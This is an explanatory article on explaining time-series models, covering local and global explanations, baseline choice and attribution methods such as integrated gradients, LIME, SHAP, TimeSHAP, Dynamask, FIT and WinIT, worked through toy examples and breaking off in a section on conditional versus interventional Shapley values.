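# Explaining time-series models: local attributions, global descriptions and whether explanations generalise

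## Time-series models and what an explanation of one claims

A time series is a record of one or more quantities at successive moments, such as the voltage between electrodes on a patient's chest, the electricity a city uses each hour, or the vibration of a bearing in a machine. A time-series model takes such a record as input and returns either a category or a prediction of later values. The most accurate models are mostly neural networks with a very large number of adjustable weights, and nobody can tell from reading the weights why a particular record led to a particular output. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to explain why. It developed largely through work on images and tables. In *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022) found that the number of publications on explaining time-series classifiers began to rise only around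 2019, and they suspected that the field was biased towards images.

### Two tasks, one notation

The input *x* is an array of *D* variables by *T* time steps, and *x*(*d*, *t*) is the value of variable *d* at step *t*. The model is a function *f*, and its output is *f*(*x*).

In classification, the output is a category. For example, a ten-second heart trace (electrocardiogram, or ECG) with 12 leads, each read 100 times a second, has *D* = 12 and *T* = 1,000, so the model takes in 12,000 numbers. It outputs a probability for each class, such as 0.93 for "heart attack" and 0.07 for "no heart attack". In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) include a network for this diagnosis among their medical examples, and they expect clinicians to use the explanations to check which patterns the diagnosis is based on.

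In forecasting, the output is the next *H* steps of the series, where *H* is the horizon. A week of hourly electricity demand for one city has *D* = 1 and *T* = 168, and a forecast for the following day has *H* = 24. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, express both tasks as the probability of an output given the series so far, with only the range of possible outputs changing. But a forecast is harder to explain because the value for 18:00 may depend on quite different readings from the value for 03:00, so a question about why the model made this forecast needs to specify the hour. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, criticise existing methods on this point and propose a table with one score for each pair of past step and forecast step. In the electricity example, a single forecast would have 168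 × 24 = 4,032 scores.

### How a series differs from a picture or a table

Neighbouring values in a series depend on each other, and statistical dependence between values at different times is called autocorrelation. If the mean and variance of the series stay constant, the usual measure at lag *k* is the correlation between the value at one step and the value *k* steps later. For hourly electricity demand, it is high at lag 1, falls over the next few hours and rises again at lag 24, because people cook and switch on lights at much the same time every day. If the city drew 940 megawatts at 17:00, 950 at 18:00 and 930 at 19:00, anyone could guess the middle reading from the other two to within a few per cent. Because the neighbouring readings contain much of the same information, it is hard to determine how much the middle one alone contributed to a model's output. Theissler and colleagues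 relay the warning that LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score parts of an input by altering them and recording how the output changes, assume independent inputs, which adjacent readings are not. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García and Hidalgo, 2025) lists drifting averages, seasons, mixed reporting frequencies and abrupt changes of regime as further reasons why standard explanations can become unreliable for economic data.

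A time step has a less fixed meaning than a column in a table. Column 3 of a patient database holds age for every patient, but in a heart trace an abnormal beat may begin at step 210 for one patient and at step 640 for the next, so a statement about step 210 for the first patient does not apply to the second. Some classifiers allow for this by sliding a short characteristic shape along the whole series and recording only the smallest distance between the shape and the series, wherever it occurs.

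The meaning of a time series can also lie in a shape or a rhythm rather than in the values. Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020) show this in *timeXplain* with a recording from a standard collection in which an actor either draws a gun or points a finger. They gave the same series to two classifiers. For the classifier that matches shapes, the dip after the actor lowered the arm contributed most. For the one that uses frequency content, low frequencies contributed during the draw and the dip, and high frequencies contributed while the arm was coming down. Highlighting a stretch of time would have explained the first classifier adequately but the second only partly, because it would have left out the frequencies.

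People cannot easily see whether the highlighted stretch of a time series is right. Theissler and colleagues point out that any viewer can judge an explanation that highlights the comb in a photograph labelled "rooster", whereas a series often makes no sense without training in the subject. Rojat and colleagues think even specialists struggle. An ECG is one of the easier cases, because cardiologists have names for its waves. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) cites it as a signal on which highlights can be compared with known patterns, but expresses doubt that the same comparison works on less familiar signals. De Felice and colleagues note that "onset of tachycardia" is much more useful to a clinician than "timestep 47". They distinguish opacity about how the computation runs from opacity about whether its steps correspond to anything an expert would recognise.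 A model can be free of the first kind and still have the second.

### Local and global claims

Different evidence can refute local and global explanations. A local explanation is a claim about which steps drove the output *f*(*x*) for one input *x*. For the heart trace, it might be that the values between steps 410 and 440 in the third lead account for most of the 0.93. The model's outputs for other patients cannot refute this. A global explanation is a claim about how *f* behaves over a population of inputs. An example is that, over all the traces a hospital recorded last year, *f* gives a high probability whenever a certain stretch after each beat lies well above the resting level. One contrary trace counts against a global explanation, and the claim is indefinite unless it specifies the population.

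The two surveys define global explanations slightly differently. For Theissler and colleagues, a global explanation is valid for the whole set of possible inputs. Rojat and colleagues accept "a set of samples or for the entire dataset", so an average of highlights over the training examples of one class qualifies. Rojat and colleagues also classify some methods by how the computation runs. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, yields local explanations if its memory covers one series and global ones if it covers several. But how a method computes an explanation does not establish how widely that explanation holds.

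Most research has focused on local explanations, and *L2GTX* (2026) finds that this is still true for classifiers. Of the 31 methods that Rojat and colleagues tabulate, 13 are purely local, 9 are purely global and 9 are a mixture. All the purely global methods are themselves readable models, so none of them describes how an existing opaque network behaves overall.

The word "drove" in the local claim implies a comparison. A reading's contribution is measured against a reference value or series that could have stood in its place, called the baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the answer completely. Suppose a model forecasts this evening's demand by multiplying yesterday's 18:00 reading, 950 megawatts, by 0.5 and adding other terms. The reading contributed 0.5 × 950 = 475 megawatts against a baseline of zero, 125 against the week's average of 700, and 25 against the usual 18:00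 value of 900. All three figures are correct answers to different questions, because they measure how much lower the forecast would have been if that reading had been zero, average for the week, or usual for that hour.

Replacing a reading with zero can also create an off-distribution input, one unlike anything the data source produces, such as a series in which a city draws 940 megawatts, then nothing, then 930. Training never constrained the output of *f* on such inputs, so a large change in the output may reflect the oddity of the altered series more than the importance of the reading. (The toy forecaster avoids this problem because it is linear, but a neural network may not.) Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, reject zero for raw readings on these grounds and replace an absent reading with its usual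 seasonal value at the current level of the series. Mujkanovic and colleagues tried averages over a reference collection, using either a separate average for each step or a single one for all steps, and random noise with matching mean and variance. They concede that no replacement is completely free of information. Their alternative is to paste in stretches of a real series from the collection. The scores then describe how the model distinguishes *x* from that particular series, and they can miss stretches that also mattered to the output.

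### What an explanation can consist of

Theissler and colleagues sort explanations by how much of a series each one refers to. The smallest unit is the time point. A time-point explanation consists of a relevance score for every variable at every step, which comes to 12,000 scores for the heart trace. Researchers call these scores attributions and usually draw them as a heatmap over the curve.

A subsequence is a run of consecutive values. The review calls it proper if it is taken directly from an actual series, and improper if it is a typical shape that need not occur exactly in any series. The best-known improper subsequence is the shapelet, a short curve whose distance from a series helps to separate the classes. Explanations can also use whole series, such as prototypes and counterfactuals. A prototype is an example that represents a group of inputs with the same output. A counterfactual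 is a plausible series as close as possible to *x* that gives a different output. For example, a trace might have been classified as healthy if one bump were flattened. Summary statistics of an entire series also belong to this group. The remaining explanations are rules, formulas about order in time, and graphs of which signal influences which.

According to *CoLaX* (2026), research has been moving from scores for individual points towards subsequences and patterns. Theissler and colleagues describe a small study that shows one reason. Two doctors examined highlighted points on ECGs and found no medical significance in them, because the highlights never covered a whole interval that doctors work with. On a second dataset, they judged about half of the explanations correct.

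An explanation's form does not determine its scope. A shapelet can be part of a decision tree that is the entire classifier, or part of a rule about one patient's trace that specifies which stretch had to be present or absent for that one output.

### Faithful, plausible, and readable by design

The two doctors established only that the highlights made no sense to them. The classifier may well have relied on those scattered points. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language software whose distinctions also apply to time-series models, calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Medically meaningless highlights can be faithful, in which case they are a useful warning about the classifier. The dangerous case is a persuasive explanation that has little to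 do with the model's computation.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, but the highlights would not show how the system reached them. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), participants said that a LIME explanation helped them understand the prediction in 86 of 200 cases and a SHAP explanation in 82 of 200, while with no explanation they reported understanding it in 7 of 200. These figures do not show whether the participants'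 understanding was correct.

Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself, and the tests are indirect. For example, if a heatmap marks certain steps as decisive, erasing them should change the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. In the table by Rojat and colleagues, 19 of the 31 methods came with no evaluation of their explanations, either by experts or by measurement.

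Most of the methods so far are post-hoc, meaning they explain an already trained model that was not designed to be readable. The alternative, which the reviews call ante-hoc, is a model whose own structure is the explanation, such as a small decision tree. The distinction is not sharp. Theissler and colleagues classify TSInsight, a method that passes the series through a second network to suppress irrelevant parts, as post-hoc, while Rojat and colleagues classify it as ante-hoc.

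Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a model's explanations need testing for faithfulness even when the model is designed to be readable, because "inherently interpretable" is a claim like any other. Their example is attention weights, the internal numbers by which many networks emphasise parts of their input. Researchers had taken these weights for explanations until experiments cast doubt on that reading. In forecasting, Zheng and colleagues tested the built-in explanations of several readable designs and report poor faithfulness. Their own model subtracts the level and the usual daily pattern, cuts what remains into short patches, and computes the forecast from only the patches that a gate selects. They report that it matches leading opaque forecasters while using 14 to 20 per cent of the observations.

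The guarantee holds only with the level, scale and daily pattern fixed, as the paper states. The network that sets the gates also takes the excluded patches as input, so a reading outside the explanation can still change the forecast by changing which gates open. The faithfulness test deletes a patch by resetting it to the usual pattern. The model was built around this definition of absence, so the test may favour it over its rivals.

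### "Global" in forecasting

Forecasters use "global" in their own sense, to describe a single model trained across many series rather than a separate model for each. In *LoMEF*, Rajapaksha, Bergmeir and Hyndman (2021) note that such models had won or dominated recent forecasting competitions, and aim to give local explanations of them.

"Global" describes the training data in "global model" and the scope of the claim in "global explanation", so a global model can have local explanations. Suppose an electricity company trains one network on the demand of 1,000 districts. The network is a global model because it is trained on many series. An account of why its forecast for one district is high tomorrow is a local explanation. Rajapaksha and colleagues obtain such explanations by fitting a surrogate, a simple classical forecasting formula that imitates the network's forecasts for that one series.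 A global explanation would be a statement that the reading 24 hours earlier dominates the next-day forecast across all 1,000 districts. A model trained on a single district can also have a global explanation, which covers all the weeks in its record.

### This input, the model, and elsewhere

We can ask whether an explanation is true of this input, whether it is true of the model in general, and whether it stays true elsewhere, and the answers can differ. Suppose a stretch after the main spike of each beat accounts for the 0.93 on one patient's trace, and a sound test on that trace confirms it. The same might hold for 600 of 1,000 traces from the same hospital, while the output for the other 400 depends on a slow drift in the signal caused by loose electrodes. The claim "The model diagnoses from the stretch after the spike" would then be true for this patient but false of the model in general.

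Even if the explanation held for all 1,000, it could still fail at a second hospital whose recorders filter the signal differently. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model or explanation and the data it is later applied to. The explanation could also fail when engineers retrain the classifier, because new weights give a new function, which may reach the same diagnosis in a different way.

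Jacovi and Goldberg think no explanation can be faithful on every input, because any explanation simplifies and so must be wrong on some of them. They want researchers to state how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and in which region of the input space. Rojat and colleagues see little point in an explanation that holds only in a very small region if slight noise can radically change the model's behaviour.

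## How local attributions are computed

A time-series model almost always needs a complete series as input, so we cannot simply delete a reading to measure its effect. Every attribution method therefore needs a substitute for deletion. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed 105 works and concluded that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as the choice of reference value and of which altered inputs count as local. Most of the definitions below come from work on images, text and tables, but they also apply to a series if each of its *D* × *T* values counts as one input.

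A toy model that multiplies the readings from two time steps, *f*(*x*) = *x*₁*x*₂, illustrates these choices. For the input (2, 3), its output is 6. If either reading were zero, the output would be zero whatever the other reading was, so there is no obvious way to divide the 6 between them.

### Gradients

The cheapest attribution is the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each reading. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to rank pixels by their influence on an image classifier. They start from a linear model, where the size of a weight shows the importance of its pixel. A neural network is not linear, but close to any one input *x* a linear approximation holds:

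*f*(*z*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ = ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ at *x*

The score of input *i* is the absolute value of *w*ᵢ, and a single backward pass produces all the scores. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of the three colour-channel scores at each pixel. The same rule would give a series with *D* variables one score per time step.

In the toy model, the slope with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂ and the slope with respect to *x*₂ is *x*₁, so the gradient at (2, 3) is (3, 2). Raising the first reading by 0.01 takes the output to 6.03, while raising the second by 0.01 takes it to 6.02. The gradient method removes no readings and needs no baseline. Its scores show which reading would change the output most if it moved slightly from its current value. The scores also depend on the units. If a hospital recorded temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, the gradient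 for temperature would shrink by a factor of 1.8 in an otherwise identical model.

Gradients can understate an input's contribution to the output because they measure only the effect of a small change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that equals *x* up to *x* = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the whole difference between *f*(0) = 0 and *f*(2) = 1. Similarly, a heart-trace classifier whose output has levelled off near its maximum could have tiny gradients for the readings that raised the output to that level.

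One common variant multiplies each gradient by the reading itself. *Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) includes it in a benchmark of time-series attributions. On the toy model, the variant gives (6, 6), which adds up to twice the output. It does not help with the levelled-off function either, because the gradient there is zero and so the product is also zero.

### Integrated gradients

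Sundararajan and colleagues deal with flat regions by averaging the gradient over the whole route from a baseline *b* to the input *x*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point *b* + α(*x* − *b*) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. In the toy model, with baseline (0, 0), this line passes through the points (2α, 3α). The slope with respect to *x*₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 3. For *x*₂ the average slope is 1 and the distance is 3, which also gives 3, so the attribution is (3, 3).

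With baseline (1, 1), the average slopes are 2 and 1.5 and the distances are 1 and 2, so the attribution is (2, 3).

The scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), a property called completeness. Here the totals are 6 − 0 = 6 and 6 − 1 = 5. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points, and completeness can be used to check the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, and they advise adding points if the total is off. With the zero baseline, their summation formula gives each toy reading a score of 3.15 at 20 points and 3.01 at 300.

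The gradient also has to exist along the route. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that it may not in common networks, because they contain operations such as taking the larger of two values. For example, if a model outputs the larger of two readings and the readings are equal, they are also equal at every point on the straight line from (0, 0), so the gradient is undefined along the whole line.

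"Removing" a reading here means fading the entire series towards the baseline, so no reading is ever absent while its neighbours are present. Halfway along the toy route, for example, the series is (1, 1.5). The scores divide the total change in output along this route among the readings. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) object in *TIMING* that scaling down a whole series preserves the relations between its past and future values, so the scores cannot show what happens when those relations break. Their variant keeps random stretches of the series at their original values.

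Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image. Time series often have no such neutral input. A flat heart trace, for instance, looks like cardiac arrest. Mercier and colleagues used a series of zeros, but had standardised their data to a mean of zero, so zero in their benchmark represented an average reading rather than a missing one.

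The attributions depend on the route, and the straight line is only one option. If the first toy reading rises from 0 to 2 before the second moves, the output doesn't change until the second starts to rise, so the attribution is (0, 6). If the second reading moves first, the attribution is (6, 0). Both routes satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

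### Local surrogates

LIME needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an input into components, switch random selections of them off, run the model on each altered version and fit a simple surrogate to the results. The usual surrogate is linear, *g*(*z*′) = *w*₀ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*z*′ⱼ, where *z*′ⱼ is 1 if component *j* is on and 0 if it is off. The weights *w*ⱼ are the attributions, and the fitting procedure chooses them to minimise

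Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]², where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²)

Here *D*(*x*, *z*) is the distance between the original input and the altered version, and σ sets how quickly an altered version's influence falls with distance. A limit on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short.

Suppose a toy reading is switched off by setting it to zero. The model then outputs 6 for the original and 0 for each of the other three versions. If the original has weight 1, each version with one reading off has weight ½, and the version with both off has weight ¼, the best fit gives each reading a score of 4, with a constant of −2.67. If all four versions have equal weight, each reading scores 3 and the constant is −1.5. The scores therefore change with the size of the neighbourhood even though the baseline stays the same. At the original input, the first surrogate gives 5.33 and the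 second gives 4.5, compared with the model's output of 6.

A LIME score is roughly the average change in the model's output when one component of the input is restored, taken over altered versions of the input in which other components may also be missing. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is strongly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the model on the altered versions and showing the result to the user.

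### Segments and frequency bands in place of points

LIME's components are words in a text and patches of similar pixels in a photograph. A single time step makes a poor component because there are too many combinations to test and because changing one reading can distort the series. A week of hourly electricity demand has 2¹⁶⁸ on-off combinations, about 4 × 10⁵⁰, and replacing one reading in a smooth curve creates a spike or notch that the model may react to. In *Towards Explainable Time Series*, Sivill (2023) adapted both LIME and SHAP on the grounds that neither accounts for dependence between time steps. LIMESegment and TS-MULE are versions of LIME that switch whole segments of consecutive readings on and off.

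Mujkanovic and colleagues define this operation exactly in timeXplain. They cut the series into slices whose lengths differ by at most one step, and they disable a slice by pasting in the same slice of a replacement series. They used at most 30 slices, which allows up to about a billion combinations of enabled and disabled slices, and sampled 1,000 of these per run. When the replacement is an average or a real series, they build or draw it separately for each class and average the resulting scores, because an average taken across several classes may not be meaningful.

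The score of a segment approximates the sum of the scores its parts would have had. If the two toy readings form one segment, the segment gets the full 6 against a baseline of zero, and the score no longer shows which reading mattered more. If a long segment contains one short decisive spike, the whole segment gets the credit. If segments are very short, there are too many combinations to sample, and the surrogate starts to fit chance differences. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend the largest number of segments at which the scores remain stable over repeated runs.

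Components can also be defined by frequency, because a series is a mixture of slow and fast oscillations. For example, timeXplain can divide each time slice into frequency bands, with narrower bands at low frequencies. Three slices with three bands each make nine components. To disable a band, timeXplain filters it out of that slice or replaces it with the same band from a real series. The score then measures how much the model's output depends on, for example, fast oscillation in the last third of the recording.

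The toy model shows how much this can change. The series (2, 3) is the sum of its average, (2.5, 2.5), and a fluctuation, (−0.5, 0.5), and the output is (2.5 − 0.5) × (2.5 + 0.5) = 6.25 − 0.25. The average alone gives an output of 6.25 and the fluctuation alone gives −0.25, so these are their scores. For the same model and input, also with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gave (3, 3) for the two time steps. A reader cannot tell from those scores that the difference between the readings lowers the output.

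Attributions can mislead when the components being scored don't match the features the model uses. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe a classifier that uses only frequencies. Disabling a slice containing a spike weakens the frequency that the classifier relies on, so the slice scores highly even though no particular moment matters to the model. Similarly, Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain why.

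### Shapley values and TimeSHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In an attribution, the players are readings or segments. The payoff *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the members of the set *S* are present. If *N* is the set of all *n* players, the value of player *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)], summed over all sets *S* ⊆ *N* without *i*

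This is the change in output when *i* arrives, averaged over every order in which the players could arrive. In the toy model, the two readings can arrive in either order. With baseline (0, 0), a reading adds nothing if it arrives first and 6 if it arrives second, so each reading gets 3. With baseline (1, 1), the output is 1 with neither reading, 2 with only the first, 3 with only the second and 6 with both. The first reading adds 1 or 3, for an average of 2, and the second adds 2 or 4, for an average of 3.

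Integrated gradients give the same results here, because the toy output is linear in each reading when the other is held fixed. For other functions the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(*x*₁, *x*₂), the smaller of two readings, at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first reading, because it is the smaller all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each reading ½, because the output stays at zero until both readings have been changed from the baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

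Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to model predictions. They prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a constant plus one score per input, only Shapley values have three properties: the constant and the scores add up to the model's output; an absent input scores zero; and if the model changes so that an input's contribution stays the same or rises whichever other inputs are present, its score does not fall. The theorem requires a definition of an absent input but does not specify one.

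Lundberg and Lee themselves define *v*(*S*) as the model's average output over inputs that share the known readings. This is hard to compute, so in practice they draw the missing readings from the data as if they were independent of the known ones. If they also treat the model as linear, they can replace the missing readings with their averages. According to Sarpong and Commey, drawing the missing readings independently gives the same result as the definition only when the inputs are independent, which the readings of a series rarely are.

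The Shapley sum has too many terms to compute in full for more than a few components. KernelSHAP instead fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but with weights that make the result equal the Shapley values. If *k* of *M* components are present, the weight is (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*)], where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* components from *M*. With four segments, a version with one or three present has weight ¼, and a version with two present has weight ⅛. The weight is infinite when none or all are present, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the input. LIME's usual weights do not force this match, so its totals for the toy model were 5.33 and 4.5 instead of 6.

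*TimeSHAP* (2020) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent models. Its players can be events, each consisting of all the variables at one time step. The number of combinations doubles with every additional event, but recurrent models seldom retain much about the distant past. The method therefore splits the sequence into an older and a more recent part and computes exact Shapley values for the two. If the older part's importance is below a chosen tolerance, all its events become a single player. With 20 events, merging the oldest 12 reduces the number of combinations from about a million to a few hundred.

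An attribution for the final prediction alone can miss what the model did earlier. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024), a study of intensive-care patients, therefore extends TimeSHAP to every intermediate prediction. The prediction at each step *t* has its own set of scores, which covers all the steps up to *t*.

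### Learned masks

Dynamask finds its scores by optimisation. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) defines a mask with one entry *m*(*d*, *t*) for each variable at each step, where a higher entry means a more important reading. In the simplest version, an entry of 1 keeps the reading, an entry of 0 replaces it, and anything in between mixes the two:

*x̃*(*d*, *t*) = *m*(*d*, *t*) × *x*(*d*, *t*) + [1 − *m*(*d*, *t*)] × *r*(*d*, *t*)

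The trained model stays fixed while an optimiser adjusts the mask to keep the output for *x̃* close to the output for *x* while leaving as few readings as possible in place. The replacement *r*(*d*, *t*) depends on nearby values of the series. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024), for example, uses a moving average of the same variable's earlier values.

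Replacing a reading with the average of recent values removes any sudden change but keeps the recent level. If a patient's temperature has been 39 degrees for hours, replacing the latest value this way changes almost nothing, even if the model relies heavily on the fever. The mask selects a small set of readings that would preserve the model's output if every other reading were replaced by its recent average.

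In the toy series, replacing the second reading with the one before it turns (2, 3) into (2, 2), and the output falls to 4. The first reading has no predecessor, so it needs a different replacement. Suppose instead that removal sets a reading to 1 and the mask may keep only one reading. Keeping the second gives an output of 3 and keeping the first gives 2, so the mask keeps the second. If removal sets a reading to zero, the output is zero in both cases, and the mask could keep either reading.

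Mask entries do not add up to the model's output, so they cannot be read as shares of it. If two readings carry the same information, the mask can keep one and drop the other, even though the model uses both. The heatmap also depends partly on the settings. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) explains that Dynamask penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring steps. The width of a smooth highlighted stretch may therefore come from the penalty rather than the model. Mercier and colleagues name the strength of this penalty and the permitted size of the highlighted area as Dynamask's weak points, because a user has to choose both.

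### Replacements from a generator

Replacing readings with zeros, averages or smoothed values can produce a series that would never occur. FIT and WinIT avoid fixed replacements by training a second model, a generator, to produce plausible values for unobserved readings from the observed ones.

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, designed FIT for models that update their prediction as each new set of readings arrives, as a patient monitor does. They measure the change in the predicted probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The importance of a set of readings *S* at step *t* is

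*I*(*S*, *t*) = KL(*P*ₜ ‖ *P*ₜ₋₁) − KL(*P*ₜ ‖ *P*(*S*))

*P*ₜ is the prediction after all the readings at step *t* have arrived, and *P*ₜ₋₁ is the prediction from the earlier readings alone. *P*(*S*) is the prediction when only the readings in *S* are observed at step *t* and the generator fills in the others. The first term is the total shift in the prediction at that step, and the second is the part of the shift that *S* doesn't explain.

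FIT scores each new reading by how much of the change in the prediction it would have produced alone. Unlike the other methods, it keeps the reading being scored and removes the other new readings. Suppose a new set of readings raises a patient's predicted risk from 0.2 to 0.8, a total shift of 0.83 measured by KL divergence. If the new heart rate alone would have raised the risk to 0.7, the unexplained part of the shift is 0.03 and heart rate scores 0.81. If the new blood pressure alone would have raised the risk to only 0.3, blood pressure scores 0.30.

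*Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) introduced WinIT, which accounts for delayed effects. For example, a blood test at 14:00 may affect the prediction at 16:00 but not the one at 14:00. WinIT computes *I*(*S*, *a*, *b*), the importance of the readings *S* at time *a* for the prediction at time *b*, and combines the results over a window of *N* predictions. With hourly predictions and *N* = 3, the score for the blood test covers 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00. According to *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), WinIT removes a reading by sampling a replacement from the generator. The score therefore measures how different the predictions in the window would have been if the reading had taken another plausible value.

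The effect of removing a reading then depends on how predictable it is. If a 2 is usually followed by another 2, the generator replaces the second toy reading, 3, with a 2, and the output falls from 6 to 4. If a 2 is always followed by a 3, a good generator puts the 3 back, the output stays at 6 and the second reading scores zero, even though the model multiplies by it. So a low score may mean that the model ignores the reading or that its value can be predicted from the other readings. The generator can also be wrong, and its errors affect the scores.

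### Why correct methods disagree

On the toy model, the gradient gives the first reading a larger attribution, a baseline of zero gives both readings equal attributions, and a baseline of one gives the second a larger attribution. All three results are arithmetically correct. We can't say which reading mattered more until we specify the baseline and whether we are asking about a small change to a reading, its complete removal or something else.

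Attribution methods also disagree on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that asking which explanation is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers.

Attribution methods give different rankings partly because they treat direction differently. Integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP give a negative score to a reading that lowers the model's output. Jang and colleagues point out that Dynamask, FIT and WinIT report only magnitude. A reading that counts strongly against a diagnosis could therefore appear at the bottom of a signed ranking and at the top of an unsigned one.

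Sarpong and Commey stress that attributions generally do not measure causal effects. If integrated gradients give yesterday's 18:00 demand reading a score of 125 megawatts, that score is the reading's share of the difference between the forecast and the model's output for the baseline. It does not mean that demand this evening would be 125 megawatts lower if the city had used less electricity yesterday.

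Two analysts who use the same method, baseline, segments and model output should get the same scores, apart from sampling error. If integrated gradients do not add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), the sum that approximates the integral has too few points or the software has a bug. If LIME gives a different ranking each time it runs on the same series with the same settings, it needs more samples.

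## How dependence between time steps distorts attributions

Neighbouring readings in a time series share much of their information, so a reading can help predict a model's output even if the model never uses that reading. Researchers disagree about whether an attribution should give such a reading any credit. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a preprint from July 2026, argues that it should not, and that most existing methods give it credit anyway. The argument concerns forecasting models and is based on a series of only two readings, so readers can check it by hand.

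### Three models of a two-step series

The second reading follows from the first, plus some random noise:

*X*₂ = δ*X*₁ + ε

The preprint compares three models that forecast the next value:

- *f*₁ = β*X*₂
- *f*₂ = β*X*₂ + γ*X*₁
- *f*₃ = β*X*₂ + γ(*X*₂ − δ*X*₁)

Under *f*₁, the first reading matters only because it influences the second, which the preprint calls a mediated dependence. Under *f*₂, it also affects the forecast directly. The third model belongs to a special case without noise, where *X*₂ equals δ*X*₁ exactly. The bracket in *f*₃ is then zero for every series the source can produce, so the forecasts of *f*₃ and *f*₁ differ only on series that never occur.

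The examples below use β = 1, δ = 0.8, *x*₁ = 1 and, unless stated otherwise, γ = 1. Both readings have a mean of zero.

The "marginal influence" in the preprint's title is the amount by which knowing *X*₁ alone shifts the expected forecast, averaged over the data. Under *f*₁ it is |βδ| times the average distance of *X*₁ from its mean, and under *f*₂ it is |βδ + γ| times the same distance. If γ = −1.6, the multipliers are 0.8 and |0.8 − 1.6| = 0.8. A model that ignores the first reading and a model that subtracts 1.6 times that reading therefore get the same score, and no threshold can separate them. If γ = −0.8, the score for *f*₂ is zero even though *f*₂ uses *X*₁. This part of the argument is sound, but it counts only against methods that measure marginal influence.

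### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

The Shapley formula needs *v*(*S*), the model's output when only the readings in *S* are present. Researchers call Lundberg and Lee's definition of it conditional and their practical shortcut interventional:

- Conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ]
- Interventional: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ)], where *X*ᵣ stands for the remaining readings

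Suppose a city drew 940 megawatts at 17:00 and the 18:00 reading is missing. The conditional version fills the gap using days when demand at 17:00 was also 940 megawatts. The interventional version uses every day, including holidays when the city drew 600.

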